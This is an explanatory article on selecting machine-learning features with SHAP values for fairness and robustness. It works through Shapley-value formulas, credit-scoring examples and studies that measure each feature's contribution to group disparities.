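# Selecting features with SHAP values for fairness and robustness

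## SHAP values, feature selection, and measures of fairness and robustness

A lender may find that its machine-learning model predicts loan repayment well but approves one group of applicants less often than another. The lender then has to decide which of the model's inputs to change, and SHAP values are among the most common tools for this. A SHAP value is the share of one prediction credited to one input, computed with a method from game theory. Data scientists adopted SHAP values mainly to explain predictions, for instance to work out which facts counted against a refused applicant. Many now also use them to decide which inputs a model should keep, usually for accuracy, though some researchers do so to make a model fairer or more robust.

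A feature is an input variable, such as income or the number of late payments, and feature selection means choosing which features a model will use. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, describe it as a search for the subset of features whose model scores best on a chosen measure, while keeping down a penalty that grows with the number of features. Part of that penalty is financial, since someone has to collect, store and check every feature, and credit data can have hundreds of them. The raw data that the instalment lender Home Credit released in 2017 contain 649. A model with fewer features is also easier to explain to a customer or a regulator.

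Cutting features can raise accuracy, because a model with many weak inputs tends to learn accidental patterns in its training data. In *Shapley Feature Selection*, Gramegna and Giudici (2022) report a model with 49 features and an AUC of 0.8137. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) A stepwise search that kept 27 features raised the AUC to 0.8294. The LASSO, a regression method that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, kept seven, and the AUC fell to 0.8012.

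Forty-nine features have about 563 trillion subsets, too many to try, so every practical method is a shortcut. Wrapper methods train a series of models, adding or dropping features each time. Filter methods skip the training and rank features by some property of the data, such as their correlation with the outcome. Selection with SHAP values needs only one trained model. It scores every feature in that model and keeps the ones with the highest scores.

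If the search aims only for accuracy, the lender's original problem may remain or even get worse. In *REFRESH*, Sharma, Dutta and colleagues (2023) point out that such a search can discard features that would have made the model fairer or more robust, and can keep features that make it less so. Repeating the search with several aims takes a lot of computation on large data sets, so they propose feature reselection, which changes the feature set of an existing model to improve a second property while keeping its accuracy close to what it was. Whether SHAP values can guide that change depends on what they measure.

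### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the underlying formula in 1953 as a way to divide the earnings of a group among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Game theorists call the employees players, any group of them a coalition, and the rule that gives each coalition its profit a game. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

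$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all $d$ players, and $S$ is a coalition of $|S|$ players that does not include player $i$. The coalition earns $v(S)$, and the term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$, which is the extra amount the coalition earns when $i$ joins. The sum is over every coalition that $i$ could join, including the empty one.

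The fraction in front of the bracket is a weight. If the players arrive one at a time in random order, the fraction is the share of the $d!$ possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. The Shapley value is thus a player's average marginal contribution over all orders of arrival. For example, if two employees earn nothing alone and 10 together, whoever arrives second adds the whole 10. Each employee arrives second in half of the orders, so each receives 5.

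Four axioms single out this formula, in the sense that no other rule satisfies all of them:

- **Efficiency.** The players' values add up to what the full group earns, with nothing left over.
- **Null player.** A player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same value.
- **Additivity.** If two games are added together, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of that player's values in the separate games.

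The axioms describe how to divide a total fairly. Fryer and colleagues stress that this is a different task from selecting features, and that the axioms give no general guarantee that high-scoring features are the ones to keep.

### Turning a prediction into a game

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations". SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output for one case as the total to divide. Defining $v(S)$ is difficult because it requires deciding what the model would output if only the features in $S$ were known. A credit model that expects income and late payments, for example, cannot run on income alone. One older method, Shapley regression values, trains a separate model on every subset of features, which is impractical for more than a handful of them.

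SHAP uses the same trained model for every coalition. For a coalition $S$, it holds the features in $S$ at their values in the case under study and takes the values of all other features from background data, a set of reference cases such as a sample of past applicants. It runs the model once for each reference case and averages the outputs to get $v(S)$. When no features are held fixed, $v(S)$ is the model's average output on the background data, called the base value. When all features are held fixed, $v(S)$ is the actual prediction. Efficiency then implies that a prediction equals the base value plus the sum of its SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and it made SHAP popular.

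The choice of background data therefore matters. SHAP values always explain why a prediction differs from the average over some reference group, so a refused applicant will get different values when compared with all past applicants than when compared only with approved ones. Chen and colleagues warn about using a single reference case with every feature set to zero. In their example, a linear model takes height, weight and gender as inputs. A man's gender receives a SHAP value of 0 if zero stands for male, but −10 if zero stands for female, even though the two models are equivalent and make the same prediction for him. Averaging over real reference cases avoids this dependence on coding.

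A further choice concerns features that move together. The procedure above draws the missing values from the background data without regard to the values held fixed. This is the interventional version, also called marginal:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_S$ are the values held fixed, $b_{\bar S}$ are the remaining values from reference case $b$, and $n$ is the number of reference cases. The name comes from the idea of intervening on the numbers that go into the model, with no claim about what would happen if the applicant's real income changed. The conditional version draws the missing values only from cases that resemble the applicant on the features held fixed:

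$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,]$$

The interventional and conditional versions agree when features are independent of one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that they otherwise yield different Shapley values, and they ask researchers to report which version and which reference data they used. The interventional version reflects how the model computes its output, so a feature the model ignores gets a SHAP value of zero, but it feeds the model improbable combinations, such as a surgeon's income with a student's job history. The conditional version uses plausible combinations but shares credit among correlated features, including features the model never uses. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not take body mass index as an input. Conditional values still gave the index high importance because it is correlated with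 arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

This sharing makes it harder for a programmer to find a bug, but as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it can help someone who suspects that a model relies on race through correlated features. These SHAP values are difficult to estimate, however. In Chen and colleagues' example, few people in any data set are exactly 5.879 feet tall, so an average over exact matches would include very few people. The alternatives require either strong assumptions about the data or another model, which may itself be wrong.

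Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations, then offered approximations that assume independent features to make the computation feasible. This has caused much confusion, because an algorithm's name does not always indicate which version it computes.

KernelSHAP works with any model. It samples coalitions, computes $v(S)$ for each, and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are the estimated SHAP values. The weights favour very small and very large coalitions, where the effect of a single feature is easiest to isolate. Because it samples coalitions, its results can vary slightly from run to run. KernelSHAP is defined using the conditional distribution, but the algorithm draws values for features outside the coalition from the marginal distribution, so *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) classifies it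 as interventional.

TreeSHAP is faster and works only with decision trees and collections of them, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. It comes in two variants:

- Interventional TreeSHAP computes the interventional values exactly for a given set of background data.
- Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background data. When it reaches a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. It aims at the conditional values but only approximates them.

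*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) adds that the interventional variant depends only on the model's inputs and outputs, whereas the path-dependent variant reflects how the trees are built. Two sets of trees that give identical predictions can therefore get different path-dependent values. The difference is easy to overlook. According to its documentation, the SHAP software package defaults to the interventional variant if the user supplies background data and to the path-dependent variant if not. The developers suggest 100 to 1,000 background cases.

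The documentation also warns that, for a classifier built with the XGBoost library, SHAP values by default add up to the log-odds of the outcome, not its probability. To see how far a feature moved an applicant's probability of approval, an analyst has to change that setting.

### One prediction worked by hand

For a linear model with interventional values, the whole procedure shrinks to a single multiplication. The SHAP value of a feature is its coefficient times the distance between the applicant's value and the background average:

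$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \mu_j)$$

Take an invented credit score with two features, income in thousands of dollars and number of late payments:

score = 0.50 + 0.004 × income − 0.06 × late payments

The background data consist of four past applicants, with averages of 50 for income and 2 for late payments. The base value is 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.58. Applicant 1 earns 30 and has 3 late payments, which gives a score of 0.50 + 0.12 − 0.18 = 0.44. The SHAP value of income is 0.004 × (30 − 50) = −0.08, and that of late payments is −0.06 × (3 − 2) = −0.06. They sum to −0.14, the difference between the applicant's score and the base value.

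The general formula gives the same answer. The average score is 0.50 with only income held fixed and 0.52 with only late payments held fixed. Adding income first moves the score from 0.58 to 0.50, and adding it second moves the score from 0.52 to 0.44. Both changes are −0.08, so their average is too. The order never matters in a linear model, but it does when features interact, as they would if the model penalised late payments only for low earners. The formula then averages changes that differ from one order to another.

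In the original paper, Lundberg and Lee give the linear model's intercept, here 0.50, as the base value. However, the base value and the SHAP values add up to the model's prediction only if the base value is the average prediction, here 0.58.

The conditional version gives a different split for the same applicant. Only applicant 1 in the background data has an income of 30, so the average score among matching cases is that applicant's score of 0.44. The same holds for 3 late payments. Whichever feature joins first is credited with the entire drop of 0.14 and the other adds nothing, so each receives −0.07. If the coefficient on late payments were zero, the conditional version would still give late payments half the credit, while the interventional version would give them none. Four cases are far too few for a conditional estimate, since with exact matching each average here rests on a single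 case.

### From SHAP values to a ranking

A SHAP value applies to a single prediction, but feature selection needs one score per feature for the whole model. The usual score is the mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average of a feature's SHAP values over many cases, ignoring their signs. The SHAP package's standard chart of overall importance, the *bar plot*, shows this score. Ignoring the signs keeps positive and negative values from canceling out in the average, as the example of the four applicants shows.

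| Applicant | Income | Late payments | Score | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3 | 0.44 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 0.42 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 60 | 1 | 0.68 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| 4 | 70 | 0 | 0.78 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | | | | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Each column averages to zero if the values keep their signs, which would suggest that neither feature matters. Averaging the absolute values instead ranks late payments above income, even though income had the larger influence on applicant 1. A team that wants a model with $k$ features computes this score for every feature, keeps the top $k$ and trains a new model on them. In the example, $k = 1$ would keep late payments. Some teams set a minimum score instead of fixing $k$.

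The calculation doesn't use the true outcomes, so mean absolute SHAP measures how far a feature moves the model's output, whether towards the right answer or away from it. It also describes the model trained with all the features. A model retrained without one of them may rely on a correlated feature instead, which is one reason the ranking can fail as a selection rule.

Gramegna and Giudici found mixed results on whether SHAP improves feature selection. They ran three selection methods, each in an ordinary and a SHAP-based form. The SHAP-based form had a higher AUC with the LASSO (0.8466 against 0.8012) and with stepwise search (0.8519 against 0.8294), but a slightly lower one with Boruta, a method based on random forests (0.8447 against 0.8480). The SHAP-based form also kept more features with every method (15 against 7 with the LASSO), so the comparison does not isolate SHAP's contribution.

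SHAP values can divide quantities other than a model's prediction among its features. For example, the SHAP package can divide the model's error on each case, so that a feature scores well if it reduces the error. A lender concerned with fairness or robustness could in principle do the same with a measure of either, once it has chosen one.

### Measures of fairness

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, by which people compare a model's results. US lenders generally may not use such attributes as inputs, and Sharma and colleagues remove race, gender and age before they train their models. Even then, other features can act as proxies, which carry information about the protected attribute. For example, a home address can indicate race where neighbourhoods are segregated.

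The common measures of fairness compare what happens to each group. In the invented counts below, 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and we assume we know who would have repaid. A real lender sees repayment only on the loans it made.

| Group | Would repay: approved | Would repay: refused | Would default: approved | Would default: refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
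| Comparison group | 64 | 16 | 6 | 14 | 70% |
| Disadvantaged group | 40 | 10 | 15 | 35 | 55% |

The statistical parity difference is the rate of positive decisions in one group minus the rate in the other, so it is zero when the rates are equal. Here it is 55% − 70%, or −15 percentage points.

The adverse impact ratio (AIR) divides the same two rates, giving 55% / 70% = 0.79, where one means parity. The usual threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment practice. As *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) states it, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, so the lender in the table would narrowly fail. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which follows the US employment regulator's guidance, counts a disparity as adverse impact only if it is also statistically significant. The gap in the table is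 statistically significant at the usual 5% level with 100 applicants per group, but would not be with 20 per group and the same rates.

Lenders use the ratio too, but they often do not know an applicant's race and have to estimate it from surname and address. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) found that the true AIR in its credit data, relative to White applicants, was 86.9% for Black applicants and close to 100% for Hispanic applicants. The usual estimates of race made the ratio for Black applicants look closer to 100% than it was.

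The legal weight of such figures in US lending is in dispute. A federal rule removed the disparate-impact test from credit regulation effective July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports a lawsuit filed against the rule on October 29.

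Equalized odds requires that groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. In the loan example, the true positive rate is the share of good payers whom the model approves, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom it approves. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the measure, which allows predictions to depend on the protected attribute only through the true outcome. The model in the table meets the requirement because it approves 80% of good payers in both groups (64 of 80 and 40 of 50) and 30% of defaulters in both (6 of 20 and 15 of 50).

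So the same decisions satisfy equalized odds and fail the four-fifths rule. This is no accident of the numbers. A group's approval rate is the share who would repay times the true positive rate, plus the share who would default times the false positive rate. If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), the gap between their approval rates is

$$(p_1 - p_2)\,(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})$$

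where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares who would repay in the disadvantaged and the comparison group. In the table this is (0.5 − 0.8) × (0.8 − 0.3) = −0.15, the statistical parity difference found above. The gap closes only if the groups repay at equal rates, or if the model approves good payers and defaulters equally often, in which case it is useless. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) puts the contrast in terms of a perfect model: where groups differ in their true rates, statistical parity rules out a model that never errs, and equalized odds does not.

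The lender would have to approve 15 more members of the disadvantaged group to raise the group's approval rate to 70%. Only ten of those refused would repay, so at least five of the new loans would go to people who default. Whether this trade-off is fair depends on why the repayment rates differ, and people can't settle that with a formula.

Real lending data show a related conflict. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a fintech lender, found that the lender's model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. Adding race and gender to the model would correct both errors but break fair lending law.

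The same feature can look harmful under one fairness measure and harmless under another. For example, a feature that accurately tracks repayment may widen the gap in approval rates between groups while equalized odds still holds. A lender therefore has to choose a measure before it can determine which features are harmful.

### Meanings of robustness

Researchers use "robustness" for at least three properties. It can mean that a small change to an application, such as a typing error or a deliberate trick, does not flip the decision. It can also mean that performance is stable on new populations, so that a model trained on applicants in one region or year still ranks applicants correctly in another. Some studies instead use the output margin, the distance between a predicted probability and the decision threshold, which is easy to compute but does not measure how quickly the prediction changes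 with the inputs. If the scores in the four-applicant example are read as probabilities and the threshold is 0.50, the margin is 0.06 for applicant 1 and 0.28 for applicant 4. With one fewer late payment, applicant 1 would be exactly at the threshold, while applicant 4 could miss four payments and still be approved.

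## Scoring features by their contribution to unfairness

Mean absolute SHAP, the usual importance score, ignores which group each person belongs to, so it cannot measure unfairness. In the example of the four loan applicants, it was 0.06 for income and 0.09 for late payments. Suppose applicants 1 and 2 belong to the disadvantaged group. Their average score is 0.43, against 0.73 for applicants 3 and 4, and income accounts for 0.12 of the 0.30 gap. If applicants 2 and 3 belong to the disadvantaged group instead, the gap is only 0.06 and income accounts for none of it, although the importance scores are unchanged.

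The importance of the protected attribute is also a poor guide to a model's unfairness. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, trained a neural network on the Adult data, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further with a penalty that applied whenever changing a person's recorded sex would change the prediction. This removed the network's direct use of sex, and the importance of sex fell to zero. Yet the new network agreed with the old one on more than 98% of test cases, and the statistical parity difference between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The network had switched to using marital status and "relationship", a feature whose values include "husband" and "wife".

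Some commercial tools combine a feature's importance with its correlation with the protected attribute. A more direct approach measures how much of the gap between groups comes from each feature.

### Comparing average SHAP values between groups

The simplest such score keeps the signs of the SHAP values. For each feature $j$, an analyst averages the SHAP values within each group and subtracts one average from the other:

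$$\Delta_j = \bar{\phi}_{j}^{\,D} - \bar{\phi}_{j}^{\,C}$$

Here $D$ is the disadvantaged group and $C$ is the comparison group. These differences add up to the gap between the two groups' average model outputs, because each person's output equals the base value plus that person's SHAP values, and the base value cancels when the analyst subtracts one group's average from the other's.

In a linear model with interventional SHAP values, $\Delta_j$ is the feature's weight times the difference between its group means. For example, an invented credit score uses three standardised features: income, tenure in the current job, and the past default rate of the applicant's region.

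| Feature | Weight | Difference in group means | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.18 |
| Tenure | 0.3 | +0.1 | +0.03 |
| Region | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.08 |
| Total | | | −0.23 |

The disadvantaged group scores 0.23 lower on average. Most of the gap comes from income, and region adds to it because members of the group tend to live where defaults are more common. Tenure narrows the gap because the group has slightly longer tenure, which raises its scores.

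The table also shows the gap after fixed-model removal, which estimates the effect of dropping a feature without retraining the model. Giving every applicant the same value for tenure removes its contribution and widens the gap to −0.26. Doing the same for income narrows the gap to −0.05, and for region to −0.15. Mean absolute SHAP would not show that tenure helps the disadvantaged group. Retraining without tenure would change the weights on income and region, so the resulting gap could differ from −0.26.

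*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial by SHAP's developers, tests the score on 10,000 simulated borrowers. The simulated men and women default equally often, so any gap in predicted risk is an error. When the developers under-reported women's incomes, women's average predicted risk rose above men's, and reported income accounted for the gap. When they under-reported women's late payments, women's average predicted risk fell below men's, and late payments accounted for the gap.

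Errors in the outcomes were harder to trace. The developers next under-recorded the women's defaults, and at first no gap appeared because none of the model's features was correlated with sex. They then added a purchase score for an invented brand that women bought more often. The model used this score to reproduce the error, and the group-difference score attributed the gap to it, although the purchases were recorded correctly.

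In another run, the developers combined this error with under-reported job histories for women. The two errors roughly cancelled, so the overall gap was close to zero. The per-feature scores still showed both errors, which matters because a woman who had never bought the brand got a worse credit score than she deserved, with nothing to offset it.

The simulation suits the method because its model used trees with a single split and so had no interactions between features. Even here, the score could not show why a feature contributes to the gap. As the SHAP tutorial points out, the result for income would look the same if women really earned less. A lender can correct a reporting error and improve both accuracy and fairness, but it cannot remove a real difference in income by cleaning the data.

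The developers separated errors in the outcomes from errors in the features by adding sex to the model as an input, for diagnosis only. The purchase score's contribution moved entirely to sex, while job history's contribution did not change. This worked because sex captured the error in the outcomes better than the purchase score did.

The result also depends on which groups the analyst compares. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, search for the subgroup, defined by protected attributes, in which a feature's importance differs most from its importance in the whole data set. In COMPAS, a data set on whether criminal defendants reoffend within two years, they found that the number of prior crimes mattered much more for a subgroup of largely Native American and African American men than for the whole data set. This subgroup made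 up about 9% of the training data. Its false positive rate was only about one percentage point higher than the overall rate, and its accuracy was about one point lower.

Chang and colleagues warn that a difference in a feature's importance does not guarantee unequal treatment, because differences in other features may offset it. The sum over all features therefore matters. When they retrained the model without the prior crimes feature, the disparity shrank moderately, but performance fell noticeably. Some methods select features using a similar contrast between a protected group and a comparison group.

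### Average scores and approval decisions

The gap in average scores can be a poor guide to the gap in approval rates, which reflects the decisions applicants receive. In the earlier example, applicants 1 and 2 belong to the disadvantaged group and score 0.44 and 0.42, while applicants 3 and 4 score 0.68 and 0.78. The gap in average scores is −0.30, of which income contributes −0.12 and late payments −0.18.

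| Approval threshold | Disadvantaged group approved | Comparison group approved | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 0.50 | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| 0.70 | 0% | 50% | −50 points |

The contributions of −0.12 and −0.18 are the same in every row, so they cannot add up to the gap in approval rates. Additivity relies on averaging, which treats every change in score alike, but an approval rate changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold. An analyst could instead compute SHAP values for the decision itself, coded 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The group differences in these values add up to the gap in approval rates, but only at the chosen threshold.

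Lenders often choose a model without a single threshold in mind. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, who worked at the lender Discover, explain in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) that data scientists and compliance staff usually judge the whole range of scores. The researchers therefore measure unfairness with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution. It equals the absolute statistical parity difference added up over all possible thresholds.

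They also calculate this distance for each feature's SHAP values, and the results generally do not add up to the model's distance. For example, if applicants 2 and 3 of the four are in the disadvantaged group, income's SHAP values are −0.04 and +0.04 in that group and −0.08 and +0.08 in the other. The averages are equal, but each value must move by 0.04 to match the other group's, so the distance for income is 0.04. The distance for late payments is 0.06. The two sum to 0.10, but the distance between the groups' final scores is 0.06.

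To restore additivity, Miroshnikov and colleagues use the distance as the payoff in a new Shapley game. The payoff is 0.04 with income alone, 0.06 with late payments alone, and 0.06 with both. The Shapley values are therefore 0.02 for income and 0.04 for late payments, which sum to the model's distance of 0.06. Income's group-difference score is zero, but it now receives a share of the unfairness because its effect on scores is more spread out in one group than in the other.

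### Fairness as the payoff, with the model fixed

The same step works for other measures of fairness. The features are still the players, but the total divided among them is now a gap between groups. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) proposed an early version that works on decisions. It replaces a feature's values with random draws from the data, without changing the model, and records how much the gap in approval rates changes. The paper's example is a moving company whose hiring model takes gender and lifting ability as inputs. If randomising gender leaves women's hiring rate unchanged and randomising lifting ability raises it, the model relies on lifting ability, even if the two are closely correlated. Some features matter only in combination, so the method randomises sets of features and averages each feature's effect with the Shapley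 formula.

Begley and colleagues use the model's predicted probabilities instead. They multiply each person's output by a factor that depends on the person's group:

$$g_a(x) = \frac{(-1)^a}{p(a)}\, f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted probability, $a$ is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and $p(a)$ is group $a$'s share of the population. The features' Shapley values for $g$, averaged over everyone, sum to the average predicted probability for group 0 minus that for group 1.

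For statistical parity, this game gives the same answer as comparing average SHAP values. The factor in front of $f(x)$ is constant for each person, so each Shapley value of $g$ is that person's ordinary SHAP value times the factor. Averaging over everyone then gives one group's average SHAP value minus the other's. An analyst who already has SHAP values for the predicted probability does not need a second procedure.

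The formulation is more useful for measures that depend on the true outcome. To explain a gap in true positive rates, Begley and colleagues use only people whose true outcome is positive. A lender would therefore compare average SHAP values among applicants who repaid. For a gap in false positive rates, it would use applicants who defaulted instead.

The scores sum to the "expected" parity difference, which is the gap in approval rates if the model approved applicants at random according to their predicted probabilities, so that an applicant with a probability of 0.7 is approved 70% of the time. Few lenders decide this way, and with a fixed threshold the sum can differ from the actual gap, as in the example above.

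On the Adult data, Begley and colleagues compared these scores with Shapley values for accuracy. Marital status contributed the most to accuracy and was also a major source of the parity gap. They then corrected the network with a training method that penalises unfairness. In the corrected network, sex and relationship almost exactly offset the effects of marital status and the other features. Removing sex from that network while leaving the rest unchanged would therefore bring back part of the gap.

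The scores also help explain the experiment in which the penalty removed the network's direct use of sex. The fairness score of sex fell to zero, as its importance had, but the scores of marital status and relationship rose. The sum of the scores still equalled the expected gap, so a developer can shrink the sum only by making the model's average outputs more equal. But a developer can shift part of the sum from one feature to another, and anyone who uses the scores to choose features relies on how the sum is divided.

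Other researchers have varied the payoff or the way of dividing it. Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2023) split a classifier's bias among single features and combinations of features. *FairSHAP* (Zhu, Bian and You, 2025) divides the change in a person's prediction when the protected attribute changes among the features, and uses the resulting scores to edit values in the training data instead of selecting features.

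### Fairness as the payoff, with retraining

A fixed model shows how its current features produce a gap, but selecting features means training a new one. Pelegrina, Siraj and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining contributions of features towards unfairness in classifiers*, build the retraining into the game. For each subset $A$ of the features, they train a model on those features alone and measure its unfairness $F_t(A)$ at decision threshold $t$. The payoff is

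$$v_t(A) = F_t(A) - F_t(\varnothing)$$

where $F_t(\varnothing)$ is the unfairness of a random classifier. A positive Shapley value means that adding the feature tends to increase unfairness, and a negative value means that it tends to reduce it. Most of their measures use the absolute size of the gap, so a feature also gets a positive score if it tips the advantage too far towards the other group.

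With $m$ features there are $2^m - 1$ non-empty subsets to train on. Pelegrina and colleagues used random forests and five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn, so they trained five models per subset. Extra thresholds require no extra training. When an analysis used a protected attribute to define the groups, that attribute was not an input to the model.

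| Data set | Cases | Features | Groups compared | Measure of unfairness | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 5,048 | 7 | Black and white defendants | Gap in false positive rates | 635 |
| Law school | 3,672 | 9 | White and non-white students; men and women | Statistical parity | 2,555 per comparison |
| Adult | 22,416 | 10 | Men and women | Equalized odds | 5,115 |

On COMPAS, where a false positive is a defendant wrongly predicted to reoffend, Black defendants had the higher false positive rate at every threshold. Age category contributed most to the gap. Among defendants under 25, 66% had reoffended and 70% were Black, compared with 24% and 42% among those over 45. A model that learns to treat youth as a sign of risk will therefore label more Black defendants as risky, even though race is not one of its inputs. Scores for the number of prior crimes and the severity of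 the charge varied widely across the five folds, so their ranking is less certain.

The threshold also affected the gap in false positive rates. A threshold of about 0.35 roughly halved the gap compared with the default of 0.5. The gap nearly vanished at 0.8, though Pelegrina and colleagues suspect that the model would then also miss more people who do reoffend. A team that plans to drop a feature for fairness should first check whether moving the threshold would reduce the gap as much.

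In the law school data, the task was to predict whether a student would pass the bar exam on the first attempt. The model was much less likely to predict a pass for non-white students than for white students, and the law school admission test score contributed most to this gap. There was almost no gap between men and women, and each feature's contribution to it was close to zero. How much a feature contributes to unfairness can therefore depend on the protected attribute.

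Pelegrina and colleagues tested feature selection only on the Adult data. They measured the equalized odds gap as the sum of the absolute gaps in true and false positive rates. The marital status and relationship features contributed most to this gap, so they removed both and retrained the model. Its true and false positive rates were then much closer between men and women, which reduced the equalized odds gap.

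The two features contain much of the same information, so the Shapley value splits their shared contribution to unfairness between them. Suppose that a gap of 10 points appears whenever a model has at least one of the two. Each would then receive a score of 5, but dropping only one would leave the whole gap in place. A feature's score is its average effect over all subsets, which can differ a lot from the effect of removing it from the full set.

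Pelegrina and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy they lost by removing the two features, and left the trade-off to later work. The loss may have been substantial, since marital status contributed most to accuracy in Begley and colleagues' network on the same data. The experiment supports the claim that these scores can identify features whose removal makes a model fairer, but it does not show that the resulting model is good. Pelegrina and colleagues had also discarded cases at random until each data set had equal numbers of positive and negative outcomes. This changes the predicted probabilities, so the thresholds would not apply to a model trained on the original data.

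The number of models to train limits the method to small problems. Ten features require testing 1,023 subsets, and 20 require more than a million, which means training about 5.2 million models with five-fold cross-validation.

Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, avoid this cost by training no model at all. They define two Shapley games on the data. In one, the payoff of a set of features is the information about the outcome that the other features and the protected attribute do not supply. In the other, it is the product of three quantities:

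- the information about the outcome that the set shares with the protected attribute
- the dependence between the set and the protected attribute
- the same dependence among people with the same outcome

If any of these is zero, the set counts as harmless. A feature that predicts race but is unrelated to repayment therefore adds no discrimination by itself. They then combine each feature's two Shapley values into one score, and would remove features that contribute much to discrimination and little to accuracy.

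The scores do not depend on the choice of model, but computing them requires estimating how all the features, the outcome and the protected attribute vary together, which takes a lot of data when there are many features. Adding a feature to the set also never lowers the discrimination payoff, so no feature can have a negative score. In the earlier example, the lowest score tenure could get is zero, even though it narrows the gap.

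### Testing whether a contribution is real

A feature's score may differ from zero by chance, especially when one group is small. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) provide a statistical test for this in *Shapley meets Rawls*. They apply the Shapley value twice. In the first stage, the players are the groups, and the payoff is a rate, such as the true positive rate, divided by the rate of a random classifier. With two groups, the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between these relative rates.

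The second stage divides each group's value among the features, again by comparing subsets of features. A feature's contribution to the gap is its contribution for one group minus its contribution for the other. The test divides this difference by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. If the difference is too large to attribute to chance, the analyst concludes that the feature widens or narrows the gap.

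Amri-Jouidel and colleagues tried this on the Census Income data, also called the Adult data, with a combination of five classifiers and only four features. They measured the true positive rate, which here is the share of people earning over $50,000 whom the model identifies. The gap between men and women was 0.482 on the relative scale (95% confidence interval 0.407 to 0.557). This corresponds to about 24 percentage points, because they set the random classifier's rate at 50%.

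| Feature | Contribution for men | Contribution for women | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.424 | −0.006 | 0.430 | 0.366 to 0.493 |
| Hours worked per week | 0.257 | −0.023 | 0.281 | 0.217 to 0.344 |
| Years of education | 0.181 | 0.114 | 0.067 | −0.035 to 0.169 |
| Marital status | 0.185 | 0.481 | −0.296 | −0.439 to −0.152 |

Age and working hours widen the gap, and marital status narrows it. The interval for education includes zero, so education may not contribute to the gap.

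The separate columns for men and women show that age helps the model identify high-earning men but does almost nothing for women, a difference that a single score would hide. If this holds after retraining, dropping age would narrow the gap mainly by making the model worse for men. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues contrast this with a feature that helps one group and harms the other, where reducing the feature's role would improve the disadvantaged group's outcome.

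Marital status offsets part of the parity gap here, but in earlier studies Pelegrina and colleagues removed it as a leading source of unfairness, and Begley and colleagues found that it added to the gap. The studies used different measures, models and features. For example, the four-feature model did not include the relationship feature, which overlaps with marital status. A feature's score therefore applies only to the data, model and fairness measure used to compute it, and another team's analysis is not enough reason to drop marital status from a model.

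The scores also depend on the rule for dividing the payoff. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues repeated the analysis with four alternatives to the Shapley value and treated a feature as unfair if the difference was significant under at least three of the five rules. Age, working hours and marital status all met this criterion. One alternative, the Equal Surplus value, gives each feature the payoff it produces alone plus an equal share of the remainder. The computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of features, whereas the Shapley value's doubles with each added feature, but it ignores how features work together in pairs and larger groups. Under this rule, the contribution of age was 0.817, nearly twice the Shapley figure.

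The test took about 8 minutes for all five rules on one 56-core node of a supercomputer. The usual alternative, which recalculates the scores on 1,000 random resamples of the test data, took between 1 hour 18 minutes and 1 hour 39 minutes per rule. The two approaches mostly led to the same conclusions, but for education under one of the rules, only the resampling interval excluded zero.

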